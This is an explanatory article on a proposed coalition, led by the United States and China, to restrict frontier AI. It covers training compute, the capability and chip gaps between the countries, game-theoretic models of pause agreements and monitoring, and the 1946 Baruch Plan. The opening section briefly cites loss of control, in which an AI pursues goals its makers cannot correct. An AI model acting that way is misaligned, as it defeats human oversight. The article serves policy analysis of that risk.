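# A Coalition Led by the United States and China to Govern Frontier AI

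## What the coalition would be, and why these two countries

A coalition led by the United States and China to govern frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which the two leading AI powers agree to limit the most advanced AI and then bring other countries into the agreement. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work that produces them. A restriction is any agreed limit on frontier AI, whether it slows development or stops it. Under joint leadership, the two governments would write, run and enforce the restriction together, and other states would join once it was working.

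In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. The four researchers, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The founding group could also be wider than two countries. Finke (2026), for example, assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the members of NATO sign together with China.

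Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control, in which a system capable enough to permanently disempower humanity pursues goals that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. They also list misuse, such as large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, and war, since an AI that undermined one country's nuclear deterrent could tempt someone to strike first. They argue that a halt would address all three dangers, so a government could support one without believing in loss of control. Experts disagree about how large the risks are. In a 2023 survey of people from leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at every task, while most gave a lower chance. Scher and colleagues do not fully defend their view that developers are failing to make advanced AI safe, and they rely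 a good deal on the claim that even a 10% chance is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is 1%, or who expects large benefits from faster progress, may still want governments to monitor frontier AI but has much less reason to support a halt.

### Training, compute and thresholds

Developers make a model by training it: an automated process adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The computing power used to train and run AI is known as compute, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. People count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and writers often use the same abbreviation for both.)

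Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts the speed of one Nvidia B200 chip at roughly 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, so a single chip running at full speed would need about 66 years to do the same work. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it marks as speculative. That would take one chip nearly 1,600 years. Developers therefore link thousands of these chips together, and the ordinary chips that run cars and washing machines are no substitute. This makes compute easier to regulate than ideas, because an inspector can look for thousands of expensive, specialised chips in a building with a heavy power supply.

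A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run is subject to monitoring or a ban. A mild rule would require a company to report that it plans a large run, and perhaps to wait for approval. A cap on the size of runs is stricter, but Finke points out that a cap alone would not pause AI, even if it were set below the size of today's runs, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. It would slow progress, and governments could raise it in steps as their confidence grew. A full halt would have to cover some research as well as computing.

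Epoch AI's data show how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-4 took. But R1 scores 139 to the original GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. A threshold that caught every dangerous model in one year could miss an equally capable one two years later.

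Developers have also shifted much of their compute from pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, to post-training, which then sharpens particular skills. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training's share of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. A rule that counted only pre-training would now overlook most of the compute.

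### How far apart the two countries are in models

From 2023 to December 2025, American developers made every model that reached the frontier, as Epoch AI measures it. Chinese models matched American scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI's newest estimate covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing startup Z.ai, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by only four months since January, though that comparison does not separate models by country.

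Other estimates are similar. The US standards institute NIST judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested in November that the gap could reach nine months, after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

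Some headlines give a very different impression. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, based on one benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model 65, although the firm that runs the index had just changed its tests. Neither gap can be converted into months. Strong models tend to get similar scores on an established test, so a difference of a couple of points can represent months of work. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, with newer American models above it. The lag in months is more useful for judging how long a leader could safely wait.

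The gap also depends on what the Americans do. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute puts the actual lead at 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September, US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, a charge Beijing rejects. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is the gap that would remain if American companies slowed down. Some of China's ability is home-grown and some comes from American models and chips, though nobody has measured the split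 well. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

### How far apart they are in compute

The gap in compute is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably holds. They measured computing capacity in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger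 would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The same search found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

Comparing a single building in each country is not enough to compare the countries' compute, since a developer can spread its chips over many sites or rent them abroad. National totals are harder to pin down. ChinaTalk estimated 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China in April 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress puts the total at 4.6 million, including legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign cloud services. Even by the higher estimate, Colossus 2 alone has about a quarter as much compute as all of China can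 access. The United States also leads in expected spending. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related items, compared with $102 billion for China's main players.

China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. Qian argues that this advantage helps less than it seems to, because China lacks advanced chips and memory, and electricity cannot replace them.

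Other countries are well behind these two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, with Britain, Germany and Japan now marginal. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind and puts the United States at 56 gigawatts, China at more than 24, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14. That measure overstates AI capacity in China and elsewhere, since many data centres hold no AI chips. Among model developers, France's Mistral is a fair example of the next tier. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below what China's DeepSeek had scored four months earlier. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up.

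### Who makes the chips

All of this compute comes from a narrow supply chain, which MIRI describes in an article on countries that might stay outside an agreement. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants. TSMC depends on lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that keeps the processor supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are thus supplier states, countries whose firms make something essential to advanced AI chips.

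China is trying to build its own version of every link in the chip supply chain, with uneven results, partly because US export controls cut it off from the best chips and machines. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC, China's main foundry, makes them. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, against 90% at TSMC. Lithography is the weakest link. ASML does not ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and an older type of machine that a Shanghai firm announced in 2023 has never gone into use. The Chinese firm CXMT has begun making high-bandwidth memory on a small scale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then Huawei's problem will shift to the chips themselves, because Nvidia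 will get about nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times now. Meanwhile, China still relies on foreign technology. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to run on American-designed chips.

The United States and the supplier states together control the chip supply chain and could deny advanced chips to nearly any country without China's help, so chips alone would not explain making China a joint leader. The proposal includes China because denying it chips would work least well. China has poor substitutes for most links in the chain, millions of H100-equivalents already within reach, and developers whose models trail the American frontier by months. No other country outside the American supply chain has anything comparable, so a restriction without China would leave out the one rival able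 to continue at the frontier.

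## Why one country's restraint fails and when two countries' restraint can hold

A government that holds back its own AI companies while a rival carries on may lose its lead. Each government therefore has a reason to press on if it expects the other to do so. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps each country takes to protect itself leave both less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in the resulting race: the United States might lose it, fear of a sudden shift in the balance of power might start a war, and whoever was winning might lose control of the AI. Losing control would harm both countries regardless of who was ahead, so both have something to gain from stopping together. How much a country would lose by stopping alone depends on how quickly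 the other could catch up.

### How long a lone pause would last

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, compared with a couple of years if both countries stopped. These are rough judgements, and it is hard to say whether six months would matter because nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.

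The six-month figure assumes that a country six months behind would need six months to catch up with a leader that halts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why it could take longer. In its model, the follower gains *a* + δG each month, where *a* is the speed of its own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of that gap closed each month by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country to those behind it. While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to copy. Once it halts, the gap shrinks, diffusion shrinks with it, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

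The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let the gap be G₀ when the leader halts. After t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

This reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion from the leader to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own labs.

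Before the halt, a follower keeping pace with the leader moved at a + δG₀, so its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by that lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. If the follower copies nothing, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. For the same lag in months, the more the follower relies on copying, the longer it takes to catch up after the leader stops.

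If the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead after the leader halts, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the time of the halt. The formula then gives δ = ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13. Each month the follower closes about 13% of the remaining gap by copying and about 3% of the original gap through its own research. It closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

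The 12 months in this example is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Gan works backwards from it to the share of the follower's progress that diffusion must supply, which nobody has measured directly. In a fuller version of the model, where compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research, that share is 81%. If diffusion supplied only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. So a lone American pause might last from a few months to a year, depending mainly on how much of its progress China makes on its own.

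A one-year pause by the leading country alone could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan simulated the last stretch of development before AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. A race between the two countries ended in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone paused for 12 months and spent the time on safety research, the figure fell to 29%, and if both paused for 12 months it fell to 27%. The second country therefore adds very little to a 12-month pause, but its participation makes a longer one possible. A leader pausing alone has to restart at month 12 or be overtaken, whereas two countries pausing together could continue to month 24, which lowers the risk to 7%.

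The model's absolute probabilities are less meaningful than the comparisons between scenarios, because the model starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. If the other country instead continues its programme after that, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the one-country pause and 79% with the joint 24-month pause. In that case, a pause achieves little unless someone also restrains the country that finishes second.

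### Slowing down at home first

If most of China's progress came from American labs, the United States could slow China by slowing itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, makes this argument in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He calls Chinese progress largely "parasitic" on American progress, through distillation, imitation of visible successes such as coding agents, and, he assumes, espionage. He tentatively proposes making frontier companies spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and 20% on research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50% and that China would catch up "only a little bit".

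Gan's formulas allow a rough check on that guess. A leader that slows down without halting is never overtaken as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research advances. If the leader's speed is ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, so cutting research from 50% of compute to 20% slows the leader by 37%, well inside Kokotajlo's range. With the numbers from the six-month example, the gap would shrink to about 54% of its original size and stay there. With that smaller lead, the United States could later halt completely for only about eight and a half months before China caught up, instead of 12.

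In AI 2040: Plan A, the scenario Kokotajlo's group published in 2026, almost nothing important happens to regulation until Washington and Beijing reach a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that this might have been a mistake. He thinks American regulation comes first, because a deal is more likely once the United States has good rules working at home, and because many Americans want regulation whatever China does. China hawks disagree, saying the United States cannot regulate until China agrees to do the same.

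Domestic rules can raise or lower the worldwide risk, depending on their design. In Gan's simulations, a cap on the monthly risk that the leader may take raised the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, even though it lowered the risk from the leader's own AI. A rule that made researchers use older models raised the worldwide chance to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and so give the follower time to catch up. A rule that fixed research at 5% of compute and safety work at 25% from the start lowered the worldwide chance to 41%. Kokotajlo's rule resembles the last of these but is much looser.

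Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to act alone as well as with others, partly because they think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a lone pause would last longer than calculated, because the follower in Gan's model always runs at full speed. But if the Chinese government saw the Americans stop when it was perhaps a year behind the frontier, it might find racing more attractive than it does now. The United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead. It could not stop alone for several years, though, and people worried about superintelligence mostly want a long halt.

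### Why two rivals would both cheat

When both countries stop, the gap between them stays where it is and neither gives anything up to the other. The difficulty is that each would do better still if it alone carried on. Gan sets this out as a game in which each country either pauses or advances, with these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
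| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The numbers come from a simple account of what a government cares about. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over how the future goes is worth another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3 to each. If only one advances, it gets all the control, so surviving is worth 5 to it and 1 to the other. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Advancing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and pausing while the rival advances is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

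If its rival pauses, each country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances and 2.5 if it pauses. If its rival advances, the payoffs are 1.0 for advancing and 0.6 for pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merely promising to pause does not help, because each country would still do better by breaking its promise.

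### How much monitoring would be enough

Monitoring changes each country's incentives if it can reveal a secret advance, meaning hidden work by one country to get ahead in breach of the agreement, while the other still has time to react. That time is the response window. In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, and both return to racing. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the cheated country, while continuing to wait is worth only 0.6.

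Let inspectors uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and let the window last w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it does not. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Both countries have already paid for monitoring by this stage, so its cost does not affect the comparison. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so monitoring, m, must be at least 0.383/w.

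The monitoring rate m also has an upper bound, because monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m and either country can refuse to join. Joining is at least as good as racing only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Cooperation is possible when the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

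With a 12-month window, deterrence requires only 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a successful breakout gains only 0.7 over keeping the agreement, while a failed one loses 1.5.

A real government might not accept such odds, since on these numbers a rival that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start, 0.0556 findings a month, would catch a cheat in time slightly less than half the time. Defence ministries tend to plan around what a rival could do, so an agreement that gave them a less than even chance of noticing in time might be hard to sell to them. To keep a cheat's chance of success down to 10%, the countries would need about three and a half times that maximum.

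### Why the agreement runs down

The response window does not stay at 12 months. During the pause both countries stop developing more capable AI, but they keep building data centres to serve customers. A country that starts cheating late in the pause has more compute to cheat with, so it covers the same gap faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows more slowly, doubles every year. The follower's catch-up time then falls month by month, although nobody looking at the two countries' models would see any change. The model gives these results at successive dates:

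| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement, so both would rather race. Kokotajlo raised the same worry less formally with 80,000 Hours. He suggested that if superintelligence were a year away when a pause began in 2029, it might be only a month away by 2033 because of the compute built in the meantime.

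Cooperation depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. A secret programme begun then could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the early end to cooperation would no longer matter. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The same would happen if compute doubled every three months instead of every six.

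The countries could also make the agreement more valuable. Gan considers a term requiring both to do the same amount of safety research, with checks that they do it. This makes cooperation safer, so each country is less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. Other options are to tighten the standard for detection over time or to schedule an earlier restart.

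Cooperation has less time when the two countries are more alike, which matters because China is trying hard to close the gap in chips. In Gan's model, the follower working alone does research at only 13% of the leader's pace, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. The real gap is probably smaller. The Institute for Progress estimate in the previous section, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, would put China at about 6% of American compute, or 25% of the leader's pace under the model's rule for turning compute into progress. Gan ran a very similar case, at 27%, and found that the window starts at 9.1 months and cooperation ends at month 8.0. With equal compute and a six-month lag, cooperation could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

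Unequal prospects also make cooperation harder to sustain. A leader would expect to win more than half of the control in an open race, which gives the follower less to gain from cooperating. If the leader expected 55% instead of 50%, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it would be month 2.9. An American negotiator who insisted that the agreement reflect America's lead would shorten the time it could last.

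### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. That cost counts only resources, so it leaves out the security a country loses by letting inspectors see its facilities. Dates such as month 18.9 are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

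The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. The game's 10%, 20% and 40% represent the risks as governments see them, which are lower than the simulated risks. When Gan put the simulated risks into the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat to restart was no longer believable. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so monitoring did not deter cheating. The threat became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and cooperation then lasted until month 10.4. With a starting assumption of a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat was believable from the first day, but cooperating offered so little gain that the agreement ended almost at once. An agreement of this type seems to need a race to be dangerous enough to be worth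 avoiding, but not so dangerous that either country would refuse to race to punish the other.

The model is too pessimistic in counting the follower's breakout as a success as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the first day still finished first, at month 39.6, because the follower no longer had anyone to copy. A secret advance would therefore gain the follower little if what matters is who finishes first, but a lot if a temporary lead were enough, for example to launch a crippling cyberattack. The model also assumes that the leader's own window stays fixed at 12 months. If that window too shrinks as compute grows, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

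Racing also remains an equilibrium, because neither country gains by pausing if it expects the other to advance. Monitoring makes it possible for the agreement to hold, but it cannot make each government expect the other to comply. The game also does not apply to a government that prefers a race to mutual restraint. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously now and probably think time is on their side. If so, they would see little reason to sign. He expects this to change if they conclude that they will not catch up.

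In every variation that began with a response window, Gan found that the window had shrunk by month 24. A pause that lets compute grow gets harder to police, so negotiators cannot assume that arrangements that work in the first year will still work in the third.

### Models in which fear does the work

Two other papers from 2026 reach more hopeful conclusions without paid inspectors. They differ from Gan mainly over how tempting it is to cheat.

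*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. The winner gets superintelligence. A catastrophe has a 15% chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to beat a rival that races. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets less, depending on how large the winner's advantage is. A catastrophe costs each state C.

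The outcome then depends on C, how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. For two evenly matched states, a winner-take-all prize, and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the paper's formulas give thresholds for C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, a situation the paper calls Preemption. Between the thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the obstacle is trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction may well put C above 9. If a state that lost without a catastrophe still got 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

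Mutual restraint is harder when one state is clearly ahead, as the United States is. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time. It then pauses whatever the other does once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader holds back and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Gan's main example also suggests that the laggard is harder to restrain, because the laggard's temptation determines how much monitoring is needed.

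The disagreement with Gan depends on a single number, the chance that one country's secret advance causes a catastrophe. Gan assumes 20%. If the chance were above 34%, the advancing country's payoff would fall below the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint. Cheating would then leave it worse off even if nobody detected it, and the game would become the trust problem that Roussel and colleagues describe. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether a treaty needs inspectors because they disagree about this risk.

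The 15% figure is weakly grounded. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey, but the responses vary too widely to determine any particular estimate. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried, pointing to open letters, polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and the AI safety institutes that several countries then set up. This is good evidence of growing concern among experts and the public, but poorer evidence of how the two governments weigh a catastrophe against winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not suggest a high value of C. The model also leaves out secret cheating and any change over time, so compute does not grow and a stable pause stays stable indefinitely.

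*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how two companies that care only about profit develop AI over time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of AI capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than AI can advance at full speed. There is no risk of disaster unless the most capable AI exceeds the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means letting AI advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

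The results divide into three cases according to how risky it is to run ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the companies cannot keep up a joint slow pace, because both would earn more by racing. If it is high, a company gains by slowing down, at least for a while, even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and pacing can be equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from this middle range, a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, and this small loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety progress and more patience both make pacing easier. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium persists whenever safety progresses more slowly than full-speed development.

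In the middle range, the threat of a race sustains the agreement. Each company keeps to the slow pace as long as the other does, and both race if either departs from it. Monitoring costs nothing in the basic model, because each company sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then consider the case where progress stays hidden until a company deploys its AI model, as happens when developers use their best systems in-house for months. A company that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts. When risks are moderate, pacing holds only if the hidden period is short enough, a condition much like Gan's response window. When risks are high, pacing holds however long the hidden period lasts, because racing ahead isn't worth the risk even if the rival doesn't notice.

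In Gan, a very dangerous race can wreck an agreement because neither country would dare to carry out its threat, whereas here such a race makes the threat unnecessary. Both results can be right, depending on whether the danger falls on a country that advances alone or mainly on two countries racing each other.

The other difference is that the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a top speed that never rises, so a secret advance begun in the third year goes no faster than one begun in the first. That is less realistic than Gan's growing compute. But Fudenberg and Koh model slow, continuing progress, while Gan models a complete freeze, during which the gap between what the compute could produce and what the rules allow keeps widening. Letting both countries advance slowly might ease some of the pressure this gap creates, though neither paper tests this.

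It also matters that the players in this model are companies, which count a disaster only as lost profit. A government that cared about its citizens' lives should find restraint easier. But a government may also think its country has lost its independence if it falls behind, whereas a company would lose sales.

### Why two is easier than many

All three papers assume two players. This simplification suits the proposal for joint leadership because rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have large shared stakes. Gan takes this point from 1985 work by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, and notes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states to their game would narrow the conditions under which pausing makes sense.

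A third country joining on the same terms can make agreement harder, partly because of the two bounds on monitoring. Monitoring has to deter the most tempted member, so the lower bound comes from whichever country has the most to gain from cheating or the shortest response window. Every member has to agree to pay, so the upper bound comes from whichever country gains least for its money. A new member can therefore raise the lower bound or lower the upper bound, but it can't widen the range between them. Richer members could offset this by paying more, but the countries would then have to negotiate the shares.

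The number of parties also matters once an agreement is in force. AI changes fast, and rules written for one generation of models may fail to cover the next, as training thresholds already do. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to approve changes. Two governments can still deadlock, because neither can outvote the other.

Keeping the group small leaves everyone outside it free to keep developing AI. The same catch-up formula applies to them. A third country with little research of its own would close much of the distance quickly by copying, then slow down as it approached the frozen frontier. Scher and colleagues guess that the whole process would take a couple of years, slightly longer than the 18.9 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. If both guesses are roughly right, Washington and Beijing would have to renew the terms between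 themselves before any outsider caught up, and they would have about two years to bring the outsiders in.

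## What earlier agreements between rivals show

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Each expected the other to cheat, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1946 they failed to agree on a world authority for atomic energy. In the 1960s they wrote a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and from 1972 they limited their own arsenals. There are few such cases, and each happened only once. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, advise paying more attention to how the participants in the 1946 talks reasoned than to how the talks ended, because a single shock could have changed the result.

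### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the plants and materials for making nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan relied more on the authority's monopoly than on inspections. The committee left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

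President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. In June Baruch insisted there that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and decide how to check compliance afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. The American plan would have put the Soviet Union under international control before the United States gave up its bombs, but Gromyko's proposal required the United States to give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States was especially unwilling to do that because it was bringing its troops home and relied on the bomb to balance the Soviet army in Europe.

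Neither government changed its position much in the next six months. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that American inflexibility annoyed Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate decision. The UN's atomic energy commission still adopted his plan on 30 December, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946). But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

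Better terms might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's personal archive. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system. He probably wanted a respectable alternative to the American plan more than he wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own.

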